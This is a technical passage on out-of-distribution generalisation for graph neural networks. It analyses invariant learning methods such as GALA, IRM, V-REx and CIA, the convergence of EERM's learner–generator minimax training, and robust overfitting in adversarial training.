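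Its method, GALA, trains an assistant model by ERM and divides the training graphs according to whether the assistant predicts their labels correctly. It then looks for the part of each graph that is most similar between graphs with the same label from different groups. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIGA, the method that GALA extends. CIGA looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common, which is the wrong part if the spurious association is stronger than the invariant one.

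The table gives test accuracy on graphs with three classes. The column headings give the strengths of the invariant and spurious associations.

| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| V-REx | 77.7% | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| GREA | 82.9% | 50.3% | 39.0% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

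GALA's advantage is large when the spurious association is stronger. However, the two assumptions do not rule out Lin and colleagues' example, although the paper says they do. In the first process, the spurious feature is stronger than the invariant one in both environments (80% and 90% against 75%). In the second, it is weaker in both (80% and 70% against 85%). Each process therefore has enough variation and keeps the two features in the same order of strength across environments, yet the pooled data from the two processes are identical.

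On those data, the assistant would predict from $X_2$, the stronger feature. As with EIIL, dividing the examples by the assistant's mistakes makes the weaker feature, $X_1$, look invariant, which is true only of the first process. GALA's theorem also requires that the most informative spurious parts of the two groups share no information once the label is known. The paper presents this condition as an implication of variation sufficiency, but the condition must fail for at least one of the two processes. No two datasets in the table are mirror images of each other, so the experiment did not test such a pair.

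### How many environments are enough

A few environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features, even when the environment labels are correct. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with a positive or negative label, in which all features are normally distributed with means that depend on the label. For a given label, the means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features change.

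Suppose two spurious features have independent noise of variance 1. For positive examples, their averages are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for positive examples in both environments. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.8% of the time in both. A classifier that uses the sign of an invariant feature with averages of 1 and −1 and the same noise would be right only 84% of the time.

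For each label, the sum has the same distribution in both environments, so any rule that uses only the sum has the same risk in both, and neither IRM nor V-REx would penalise it. In a new environment with averages of −3 and −1, the same classifier would be wrong 99.8% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three environments.

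The general result for linear models is that if there are $d_e$ spurious dimensions and $E$ environments, the best invariant predictor is the optimum of IRM's objective if and only if

$$E>d_e.$$

Each new environment adds an equation that a misleading combination of features has to satisfy, and with enough equations only the invariant features remain. The theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment and excludes special cases such as duplicate environments. Arjovsky and colleagues gave an earlier condition under which fewer environments are needed as the learned representation gains dimensions. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, that condition is more demanding and does not cover what happens with fewer environments. They also report that their theorems extend to similar objectives, including the variance penalty.

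The threshold depends on the kind of problem. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) describes experiments with three environments, five invariant dimensions and a varying number of spurious ones. Adding spurious dimensions lowered the performance of every algorithm in one type of problem but did not affect IRMv1 in another.

For non-linear models, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that IRM will find the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like the ERM solution elsewhere. With 100 spurious features of unit variance, one version differs from the invariant predictor on fewer than four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution on nearly every input.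 This proves that the penalty cannot exclude such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find it.

For EERM, the natural counterpart to $E$ is the number of generators, $K$. If each generator counted as one fixed environment, five generators could handle at most four spurious dimensions under the linear theorem. But $K$ can overstate the variety of environments, because the reward allows several generators to produce the same kind of graph. Increasing $K$ also does not help with a spurious feature of the node itself, because that feature's relation to the label never changes.

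However, the generators produce new graphs in every round, so the learner encounters many more than $K$ graphs during training. This helps only if the learner does not return to features it has stopped using. In the example with two spurious features, suppose the learner relies on the sum and the generators respond by replacing the second environment with the one in which both features average 1. The sum now differs between the two current environments, but the second feature averages 1 in both, so the learner could switch to that feature. EERM does not store earlier graphs, unlike methods such as Volpi and colleagues', which keep the earlier evidence by adding every generated example to the training set.

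Lin and colleagues found that the number of environments, $K$, had a relatively small effect in ZIN, which used two by default. ZIN's adversary also revises its environments during training, so two at a time may be enough. However, their test on photographs had one main spurious attribute, gender, so it provides little evidence about problems with many spurious attributes.

### Equal risks do not fix how far a network looks

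Graphs introduce another difficulty, which remains even with real environments and correct labels. A GNN must learn how many steps away from a node the relevant neighbours are, as well as which of their features to use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, analyse this with a model in which the labels in environment $e$ are

$$Y^e=(\tilde A^e)^kX_1+n_1.$$

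Here $X_1$ holds the invariant feature of every node, $n_1$ is noise, and multiplying by $\tilde A^e$ takes a kind of average over each node and its neighbours. The label therefore depends on the invariant features after $k$ rounds of this averaging. A spurious feature $X_2$ depends on the labels of nearby nodes and on the environment.

Their Theorem 2.3 states that the objectives of both V-REx and IRMv1 have more than one solution for a GNN in this setting, and that some of these solutions use $X_2$. They also prove that both methods can learn the invariant feature when the data are not a graph. The difference comes from the depth of averaging.

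For example, four nodes have invariant features of 1, 0, −1 and 0, and their labels depend on one round of averaging each node's feature with those of its neighbours. In environment A, the only edge joins the two nodes with the value 0, so averaging changes nothing and the labels are 1, 0, −1 and 0, apart from noise. In environment B, the nodes form a ring in that order. One round of averaging gives labels of 1/3, 0, −1/3 and 0, and a second would give 1/9, 0, −1/9 and 0.

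A network that averages once and multiplies the result by 1 is correct in both environments. A network that averages twice must multiply by 1 in A and by 3 in B. No single non-zero coefficient is best in both, so a network that uses the right feature at the wrong depth fails IRM's condition and may use the spurious feature to compensate.

Equal risks do not identify the correct depth either. A network that averages twice and multiplies by 1.2 has a mean squared error, excluding noise, of 0.02 in both environments, so the variance of its risks is zero, as it is for the correct network. The average risk is lower at the correct depth, but only by 0.02, and using a spurious feature may lower it by much more.

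Networks that can learn the depth avoid the problem only if training provides enough guidance. According to Wang and colleagues, IRM and V-REx do not provide enough, because both compare only losses or their gradients across environments. A simpler GNN with a fixed number of averaging rounds cannot learn the correct depth if that number is wrong. Theorem 2.3, like the non-linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, shows that bad solutions exist but does not show how often training reaches them.

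The theorem is relevant to EERM because EERM uses the same objective as V-REx. Virtual graphs add the problem of outdated labels. If a generator turned graph A into graph B, the labels would stay at 1, 0, −1 and 0, so even the network with the correct depth would have a mean squared error of 0.22 on the edited graph.

### Comparing nodes with the same label

Wang and colleagues' remedy, cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA), compares representations instead of losses. It takes pairs of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments, and trains the network to reduce

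$$\lVert\phi(i)-\phi(j)\rVert,$$

the distance between the representations of nodes $i$ and $j$, while still predicting the labels well. Suppose that two nodes have the same label and an invariant feature of 2, but the environment raises the spurious feature from 2 to 5. A representation that gives each feature half the weight is 2 for one node and 3.5 for the other. If it uses only the invariant feature, the distance is zero.

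The comparison also helps identify the correct depth, because averaging over the wrong neighbours can make nodes of the same class look different. Wang and colleagues prove that CIA recovers the correct feature and depth in their model if the relevant pattern of neighbours for each class is the same in all environments and the network can represent it.

A network could reduce all the alignment distances to zero by giving every node the same representation, so the prediction loss has to keep the classes apart. Aligning too many nodes can also erase useful differences within a class. Alignment still requires the spurious feature to vary, and applying CIA to EERM's virtual graphs would not vary a node's own features, which are the same in every graph.

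CIA also needs environment labels, but a second version, CIA-LRA, does not. It aligns nodes of the same class that are roughly two to six steps apart in the graph, giving more weight to pairs whose neighbourhoods differ greatly in their mix of other classes but little in their share of the nodes' own class. Wang and colleagues chose this design because, in their data, spurious features varied more than invariant ones over short distances. Where that pattern does not hold, the alignment could remove invariant features.

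*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) proposes using the order in which the data were collected. For example, a robot might learn from demonstrations in which the table's colour changes slightly after each third of the sequence. The method trains an encoder to make the sequence of encoded observations look as if every item came from the same distribution, while the robot still learns the task.

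A statistical detector measures how far the sequence departs from that ideal. It ranks each new item by its distance from the closest other item so far, then places imaginary bets that the ranks will not be uniformly random. Its capital tends to grow if the distribution changes. If the distribution stays the same, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 times the initial stake. The training objective adds a smooth approximation of this capital to the prediction loss, which discourages the encoder from retaining the table's colour.

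Like ZIN with time as the auxiliary variable, this approach avoids inventing environments. It can also handle gradual changes that do not divide into groups. But the mix of labels may also change over time, for instance if a disease becomes more common in winter. Removing every trace of change would then remove information about the disease. To handle changes in how each class looks, Majumdar therefore applies the detector separately to the examples with each label. This class-conditional comparison resembles CIA's. The method still depends on what varied during data collection. If the table had the same colour in every demonstration, an encoder that retained the colour would pass the test.

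## When the training converges

EERM's alternating updates to the generators and the learner continue until training converges or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Wu and colleagues' theorems concern the objective and do not show that these updates converge. Researchers have proved convergence for some other adversarial methods, but their proofs rely on two conditions that EERM does not meet. Both sides must share a single objective, which the learner minimises and the adversary maximises, and the adversary's problem must be concave, so that following the gradient uphill leads to the global maximum.

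### The learner and the generators have different objectives

Let $V$ be the variance of the risks and $m$ their average. The learner minimises $V+\beta m$, while the generators maximise $V$ alone. If $\beta$ were zero, both sides would share the objective $V$, and training would be a minimax problem. With a positive $\beta$ it is a more general bilevel problem, whose solution is the $\theta$ that minimises

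$$F(\theta)=V(\theta,w^*(\theta))+\beta\,m(\theta,w^*(\theta)),$$

where $w^*(\theta)$ stands for the generator parameters that maximise $V$ for that $\theta$.

Suppose that $\theta$ and $w$ are single numbers and that $w^*$ changes smoothly with $\theta$. The slope of $F$ is then

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}+\beta\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}+\beta\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}.$$

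The effect of $w$ on $V$ contributes no term, because $V$ is flat in $w$ at its maximum. The last term remains because changing the learner changes the best generators, which changes the average risk. EERM's update for the learner holds the generated graphs fixed, so it omits this term.

The omission can make training converge to the wrong $\theta$. For example, let $\beta=1$, $V=1-\tfrac12(w-\theta)^2$ for $w$ close to $\theta$, and $m=(\theta-2)^2+w^2$. The best generators have $w=\theta$, which gives $F(\theta)=1+(\theta-2)^2+\theta^2$. The minimum is 3, at $\theta=1$, where the average risk is 2 and the variance is 1, so two graphs would have risks of 1 and 3. But the learner's update there uses a slope of −2 instead of the true slope of 0, so it raises $\theta$, and $w$ rises to match. With small steps, the updates settle at $\theta=w=2$, where $F$ is 5, the two risks are 3 and 5, and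 the average risk is 4 instead of 2.

### What counts as a solution

Even when both sides share an objective, the point that training should converge to is not obvious. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) compares several definitions of such a point. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing only its own parameters. At a global minimax point, the learner has the lowest possible loss against an adversary that always makes its best response.

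An artificial game shows the difference. Suppose the learner sets the risk $x$ on one graph and a generator sets the risk $y$ on another, both between 0 and 1. The variance of the two risks is $(x-y)^2/4$. If the learner chooses $x=0.5$, the generator's best choices are $y=0$ and $y=1$, and either gives a variance of 1/16. Any other $x$ allows a larger variance, so $x=0.5$ with either of these choices is a global minimax solution. Neither solution is a Nash equilibrium. If $y$ stayed at 1, for example, the learner could reduce the variance to zero by raising $x$ to 1. The generator would then do best to switch to $y=0$, and the learner would do best to lower $x$ to 0. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same function, without the factor of 1/4, as a simple example of a game with no equilibrium.

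Gradient methods make small changes, so Jin and colleagues also define a local minimax point. At such a point, no small change by the adversary raises the objective, and no small change by the learner lowers it once the adversary has made a small response. The function $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ has a local minimax point at $(0,0)$. If $y$ stayed at 0, the function would be $-x^2$, and the learner could lower it by changing $x$. But the adversary can respond with $y=2.5x$, which makes the function $5.25x^2$, so the learner's change raises it instead.

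The weakest notion is a stationary point, where the gradients for both sides are zero. Every local minimax point of a differentiable function without constraints is stationary, but some stationary points are useless. For example, a point where all risks are equal can be stationary even though the generators are supposed to maximise the variance. A global minimax point need not be stationary. In the game with two risks, the learner's gradient at $x=0.5$, $y=1$ pushes $x$ upwards, so gradient descent leaves the best solution even if it starts there.

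### Why the variance is hard to maximise

The variance is a convex function of the risks, which makes it easy to minimise but awkward to maximise. If two generators can each set the risk of their graph anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 when one risk is 0 and the other is 1, whichever generator has the higher risk. At the midpoint between these two cases, both risks are 0.5 and the variance is zero, whereas a concave function would be at least 0.25 there. Making the edits random does not make the expected variance concave. If each generator produces a risk of 1 with some probability and a risk of 0 otherwise, the expected variance is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0 and 1, but only 0.125 when both are 0.5.

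With more generators, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum below the highest possible variance. Suppose that five generators start with one risk at 0.54 and four at 0.49, averaging 0.5. Gradient ascent raises the first risk and lowers the others until one is at 1 and four are at 0. The variance is then 0.16, and any small change reduces it, although a split of two and three would give 0.24. Every arrangement in which all the risks are 0 or 1, with at least one of each, is a local maximum. Five generators have 30 such arrangements, and 10 of them have the lower variance. With ten generators, 770 of the 1,022 local maxima are below the highest variance. These figures assume that the generators control the risks directly, which is simpler than editing thousands of edges.

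The best-known guarantee for this kind of training does not cover problems with such local maxima. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) analyses gradient descent ascent, in which the learner takes a gradient step down the shared objective and the adversary takes one up. The learner's problem can have any smooth shape, as it does for a neural network, but the adversary's must be concave over a convex and bounded set. The proofs in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) also use concavity.

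The proof for the strongly concave case needs the objective to curve downwards at some minimum rate in every direction, because the adversary's best choice then moves slowly when the learner does, and the adversary can stay close to it. In the game with two risks, however, the generator's best choice jumps from $y=1$ to $y=0$ as $x$ passes 0.5. At $x=0.6$ and $y=1$, the variance is 0.04. Moving to $y=0$ would raise it to 0.09, but the generator stays at $y=1$ because the gradient there still points towards larger $y$.

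If the conditions hold, training is guaranteed to pass through a point where the learner's worst-case loss is nearly flat, with a slope of at most $\epsilon$. When the adversary's problem is concave but not strongly concave, the slope is that of a smoothed version of this loss. The table shows how much the bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows when $\epsilon$ is halved.

| Adversary's problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
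|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | 4 times | 16 times |
| Concave | 64 times | 256 times |

The parameters that meet the bound may occur early in training, and the final ones can be worse. This is less of a problem for EERM than it sounds, because in at least some of their experiments Wu and colleagues reported results from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, whether or not it was the last.

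### A game that never settles

Concavity alone does not make the final parameters converge. The standard example is the game

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy,$$

whose solution is $x=y=0$. One can think of $x$ as the weight that a learner gives to a feature and of $y$ as how misleading an adversary makes that feature. When the feature is misleading, the learner reduces the weight until it is negative. The adversary then reverses the feature, and the learner has to change direction again.

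If both sides take steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are $x'=x-\eta y$ and $y'=y+\eta x$. The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the solution:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01. After 100 steps it is about 2.7 times as large, so the parameters spiral outwards. From $(1,1)$, for example, the first step leads to $(0.9,1.1)$, and the squared distance rises from 2 to 2.02.

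The result changes if the players take turns and the adversary uses the learner's new value, so that $y'=y+\eta x'$. These updates keep $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ constant. With $\eta=0.1$, the parameters circle the solution about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it varies by only about 5% and doesn't shrink on average. EERM also alternates, but it updates the generators first.

In this game, averaging the parameters over many steps gives a point close to the solution, because positions on opposite sides of the solution cancel. Lin, Jin and Jordan note that convergence results for convex-concave games commonly rely on such averages. This argument doesn't work for neural networks, because averaging two good sets of parameters can produce a bad one.

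A variance reward can remove this cycle. Suppose one generator has $y=1$, another has $y=-1$, and the risk on each graph is a constant $c$ plus $xy$. The risks are then $c+x$ and $c-x$, so their variance is $x^2$ and their average is always $c$. A gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies $x$, the weight on the feature, by 0.8, so the weight shrinks steadily to zero. The learner does not overshoot, because it trains at the same time on graphs where the feature helps and graphs where it hurts. This benefit depends on the two generators having already separated.

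### Hardness results

Daskalakis and colleagues show that the difficulty extends beyond the cycles and poor local maxima of gradient descent ascent. They consider points at which neither side can improve the objective in its own favour by more than $\epsilon$ through a change of size at most $\delta$. For a smooth objective and a small enough $\delta$, such points always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its hardest members include computing a Nash equilibrium. No known algorithm solves these hardest problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

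A second theorem in the same paper needs no unproved assumption about PPAD. It applies to algorithms that can only query the objective and its gradient at points they choose. In the worst case, the number of queries such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. By contrast, finding an approximate local minimum of an ordinary loss takes a number of queries proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

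The hardness proof required joint constraints, which made the learner's available choices depend on the adversary's. These constraints can themselves make the problem harder. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective, such as $xy$, if the two sides have different constraints of this kind. EERM has no such constraints, because the learner's parameters do not limit the generators' scores.

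Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each parameter can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Earlier proofs used the joint constraints to keep $x$ and $y$ close together. The new proof builds a game in which every solution solves one of two hard problems. Either it solves a problem about assigning consistent values in a circuit, or $x$ and $y$ are close together in some part of the game, where they solve the other problem.

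Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect their result with the cycles that people see in practice. Gradient descent on a fixed loss makes progress because every small enough step lowers the loss. In gradient descent ascent, the adversary's step can undo the learner's progress, and their result indicates that in general no other quantity can replace the loss as a measure of progress.

These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for all smooth minimax problems, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. A convergence proof for EERM would therefore have to use some special property of the learner, the graphs or the generators. The theorems concern the hardest smooth objectives. They do not show that the variance of a GNN's risks is one of these, and the game with two separated generators is easy.

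### When the generators stop learning

The gradient of the variance with respect to each risk is proportional to that risk's distance from the average, so it is zero for every generator when all the risks are equal. Exact gradient ascent would therefore never separate generators that start out identical, even though equal risks give the lowest possible variance.

Sampling breaks the tie in EERM, but the differences in risk are small at first. Suppose one random edit per node raises or lowers that node's loss by 0.1 with equal probability, independently of the others. On Amazon-Photo's 7,650 nodes, a graph's risk then has a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the expected reward for five generators is about 0.000001. Plain REINFORCE steps were already very slow at a reward of 0.01, which is 10,000 times larger.

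The first updates also contain little useful information. An edit that raises the risk increases the variance if its graph is already harder than average, and decreases it if the graph is easier. While the generators are alike, both cases are about equally likely, so the effects nearly cancel over many samples. A generator has to drift towards harder or easier graphs by chance before REINFORCE can amplify the difference. Averaging each update over 100 sampled sets of graphs would reduce the noise by a factor of ten, but it would take 100 times as much computation and weaken the chance differences that start the separation.

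The reward vanishes again if the learner succeeds. With two generators in the $xy$ example, the variance is $x^2(y_1-y_2)^2/4$, and its slope in $y_1$ is $x^2(y_1-y_2)/2$. As the learner reduces $x$ from 1 to 0.1, this slope becomes 100 times smaller. This is harmless if the learner has equal risks on every graph the generators could produce, but if the risks are equal only on the current graphs, the generators get almost no gradient towards graphs where the learner would fail.

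A variance close to zero during training is therefore ambiguous. The learner may have stopped using the spurious feature ($x=0$), or the generators may all be producing similar graphs ($y_1=y_2$), in which case the variance penalty is zero whatever the learner does. One can test this by freezing the learner and training new generators against it from several starting points. If they produce a large variance, the learner had not become robust.

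### More generator updates and unequal step sizes

The most direct remedy is to update the generators several times before each learner update. Jin and colleagues prove that if the adversary always gets within $\epsilon$ of the global maximum, a learner that follows the gradient will on average approach a stationary point of its worst-case loss. Their bound on the squared slope of a smoothed version of that loss has a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps and a constant term, $4\ell\epsilon$, where $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradients can change.

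This theorem does not require the adversary's problem to be concave, but the global maximum is hard to find. More gradient steps only take the generators closer to the local maximum they are already approaching. If five generators reach a variance of 0.16 when 0.24 is possible, $\epsilon$ is 0.08 and the bound never falls below $0.32\ell$. Restarting the generators from different scores may help more than more steps would. The theorem also assumes a shared objective. In the earlier example, where training converged to a value of 5 instead of 3, perfect generators would not have helped, because the error was in the learner's gradient.

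A remedy that takes less computation is to give the adversary larger steps than the learner. Suppose the function is $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ and the adversary's step size is $\gamma$ times the learner's. When the steps are very small, the parameters converge to the local minimax point at $(0,0)$ if $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and move away from it if $\gamma$ is less than 1. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that when $\gamma$ is very large, the stable end points of descent ascent are the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches one.

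Lin, Jin and Jordan tested unequal step sizes on image classifiers, training them against an adversary that altered the images. The adversary paid a penalty for the squared distance from each original image. A large enough penalty can make the adversary's problem strongly concave. One method used equal step sizes and took 20 adversary steps per learner step. The other took one adversary step per learner step, with the learner's step size 20 times smaller than the adversary's. The second method had higher test accuracy for the same training time on all three datasets.

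EERM's published settings use a lower learning rate for the generators than for the learner, although the theory calls for the generators to learn faster. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the generators' gradients also depend on the size of the reward. But the reward is usually small, which makes it more likely that the generators learn more slowly than the learner.

### Making the adversary's problem concave

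A penalty on the adversary can turn a game that cycles into one that converges. Subtracting the penalty $y^2/2$ from $xy$ leaves the solution at $(0,0)$. If both players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance to the solution shrinks by about 9% per step in the long run, whereas without the penalty it grows by 1%.

For generators with a variance reward, the same remedy has an unwelcome side effect. Suppose that two generators control their risks $w_1$ and $w_2$ directly and pay a penalty for moving away from 0.5, so that they maximise

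$$\frac{(w_1-w_2)^2}{4}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[(w_1-0.5)^2+(w_2-0.5)^2\right].$$

This is strongly concave only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and its maximum is then at $w_1=w_2=0.5$, so a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence removes all the variance. Giving the generators different reference points avoids this. With reference points of 0.4 and 0.6 and $\alpha=2$, the maximum is at risks of 0.3 and 0.7. But the researcher then has to choose reference points that differ in a useful way, which is again an assumption about the environments.

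Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, obtain concavity by restricting the adversary's choice. They study agents that learn from reward in a range of simulated tasks, known as levels. Their adversary does not create levels. It chooses how often the agent trains on each of a fixed, finite set of them. If $y_i$ is the probability of level $i$ and $s_i$ its score, the adversary maximises

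$$\sum_i y_is_i-\alpha\sum_i y_i\log y_i.$$

The first sum is linear in the probabilities. The second term, an entropy bonus, rewards spreading them out and makes the problem strongly concave. For levels with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 and $\alpha=0.5$, the best probabilities are 11%, 21% and 68%. Without the bonus, the adversary would choose the third level every time.

Using the results of Lin, Jin and Jordan, Monette and colleagues prove that training reaches a policy at which the agent's worst-case objective is nearly flat. The proof has several conditions:

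- The score must make the game zero-sum, as the agent's regret or negative return does.
- Every level must keep a minimum probability, and the agent must keep choosing every action with some minimum probability.
- The agent's step size must be much smaller than the adversary's.
- Each update must average over enough attempts at the levels to limit the noise.

The guarantee covers the best policy that training visits, and Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final one to future work.

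It also excludes a popular score called learnability. If an agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, the variance of success between attempts. EERM's reward is the variance between environments, but learnability creates a similar mismatch, because the agent maximises its return and does not try to reduce the variance. Monette and colleagues suggest that bilevel optimisation might help analyse such cases.

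Their experiments departed from the theory by using a more elaborate learning algorithm and, in most tests, regularly replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. In a maze task, training with regret did best on the hardest solvable levels, as one might hope given its guarantee. In a second, harder task, their method clearly improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability, for which they have no guarantee, so good results in practice did not depend on a proof of convergence.

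The same restriction would make EERM's variance reward concave. Suppose that the graphs are fixed and an adversary chooses their weights $y_i$. The weighted variance is

$$\sum_i y_iL_i^2-\Big(\sum_i y_iL_i\Big)^2,$$

a linear function of the weights minus the square of another, which is concave. For risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, equal weights give a variance of 0.14. The maximum is about 0.20, with half the weight on the first graph and half on the third, and gradient ascent can reach it from any starting weights. The difficulty in EERM thus comes from letting the generators change the risks themselves.

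For the theorem of Lin, Jin and Jordan to apply, the adversary would also have to maximise the whole objective that the learner minimises, including the average risk. A large enough $\beta$ would then put all the weight on the hardest graph and remove the variance, as with the generators. A fixed set also has to contain graphs on which the spurious feature fails, because the adversary can no longer look for new ones.

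## How the training overfits

Training can converge and still produce a learner that fails in use. The learner may have memorised its training examples, or it may resist only the adversary used in training. The researcher may also have chosen its settings on a validation environment that doesn't represent the conditions of use. The evidence on validation includes EERM's own tests. The experiments on memorising and on weak adversaries used other adversarial methods, mostly worst-case training, so applying their results to generators that maximise the variance of risks is an inference.

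### When every risk is close to zero

Large neural networks can often fit all of their training labels. If the loss cannot be negative and the average risk is zero, the risk in every environment is zero, and so is the variance. EERM's objective is then at its minimum, whichever features the learner used, and the generators have no differences in risk to enlarge.

The variance penalty becomes small well before that point. The variance of $K$ risks with average $m$ is at most $(K-1)m^2$, which occurs when one graph has all the loss. With five graphs and an average of 0.01, this maximum is 0.0004, while the average-risk term is 0.01 if $\beta=1$. Even then, the hardest graph has a weight of 0.216 in the learner's gradient and each of the others has 0.196, so training is almost the same as minimising the average loss over the five graphs.

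EERM's virtual graphs all contain the same nodes, with the same features and labels. A network that can process a node's own features separately from its neighbours' could therefore memorise a label for each training node and ignore the edges. Its risk would be zero on every graph the generators could produce, yet it might have learned nothing useful about new nodes.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem for worst-case training over predefined groups. Their Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network could classify most images by their backgrounds and memorise the 56 exceptions. It would then score perfectly on every training group but misclassify new waterbirds on land.

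They also used CelebA, celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
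| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. Sagawa and colleagues write that worst-case training did not improve results in this regime, although their figures show a gain of 17 percentage points on Waterbirds and almost no difference on the other two datasets.

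The strong penalty on the squared size of the weights used a coefficient of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, where the usual value is 0.0001. Early stopping ended training after a few passes through the data. Both prevented the networks from fitting every training example, so the objective determined which errors remained. ERM left errors in the rare groups. With early stopping, its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images fell to 7.1%, while its average test accuracy was still 93.8%. Worst-case training still fitted the rare groups, and with early stopping its average test accuracy was only one to three points lower than ERM's. The choice of regulariser also mattered, since a stronger weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

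Some overfitting remained. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the researcher must tune. The added term is five times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 1,400, so training gives the smaller group more weight. This correction would not help EERM because all its virtual graphs have the same number of nodes, so the correction would add the same amount to every risk and leave the variance unchanged.

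Measuring the variance on held-out nodes would reveal some of the problem. If the risks on two virtual graphs are both zero for the training nodes but 0.2 and 0.8 for the held-out nodes, the variance is zero on the training nodes and 0.09 on the held-out nodes. Rewarding the generators for the held-out variance would give them something to maximise again. The learner's own penalty would still be zero, so the learner would also need regularisation.

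### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a model can memorise its training examples even when an adversary keeps changing them. Like Volpi and colleagues, they trained image classifiers on images that an adversary had altered to raise the loss.

Rice and colleagues' main adversary used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The error on attacked test images fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first planned reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this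 robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

| Dataset | Limit on each change | Lowest test error under attack | Final test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping early was the best simple remedy. With it, ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage came from when training stopped. Weight penalties and standard data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

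These experiments also cast doubt on the abrupt drop in learning rate and network size as explanations. Reducing the learning rate more gradually made the error rise more gradually but did not prevent the rise, so the abrupt drop was not the only cause. Larger networks had lower error, as they often do in ordinary training, but their error still rose as training continued.

EERM's generators also draw new edits in every round. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough to prevent memorising, because their adversary, PGD, also computed new changes throughout training. However, PGD searches for the highest loss on each image separately, while about half of EERM's generators are rewarded for making prediction easier.

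### Why a stronger adversary can make overfitting worse

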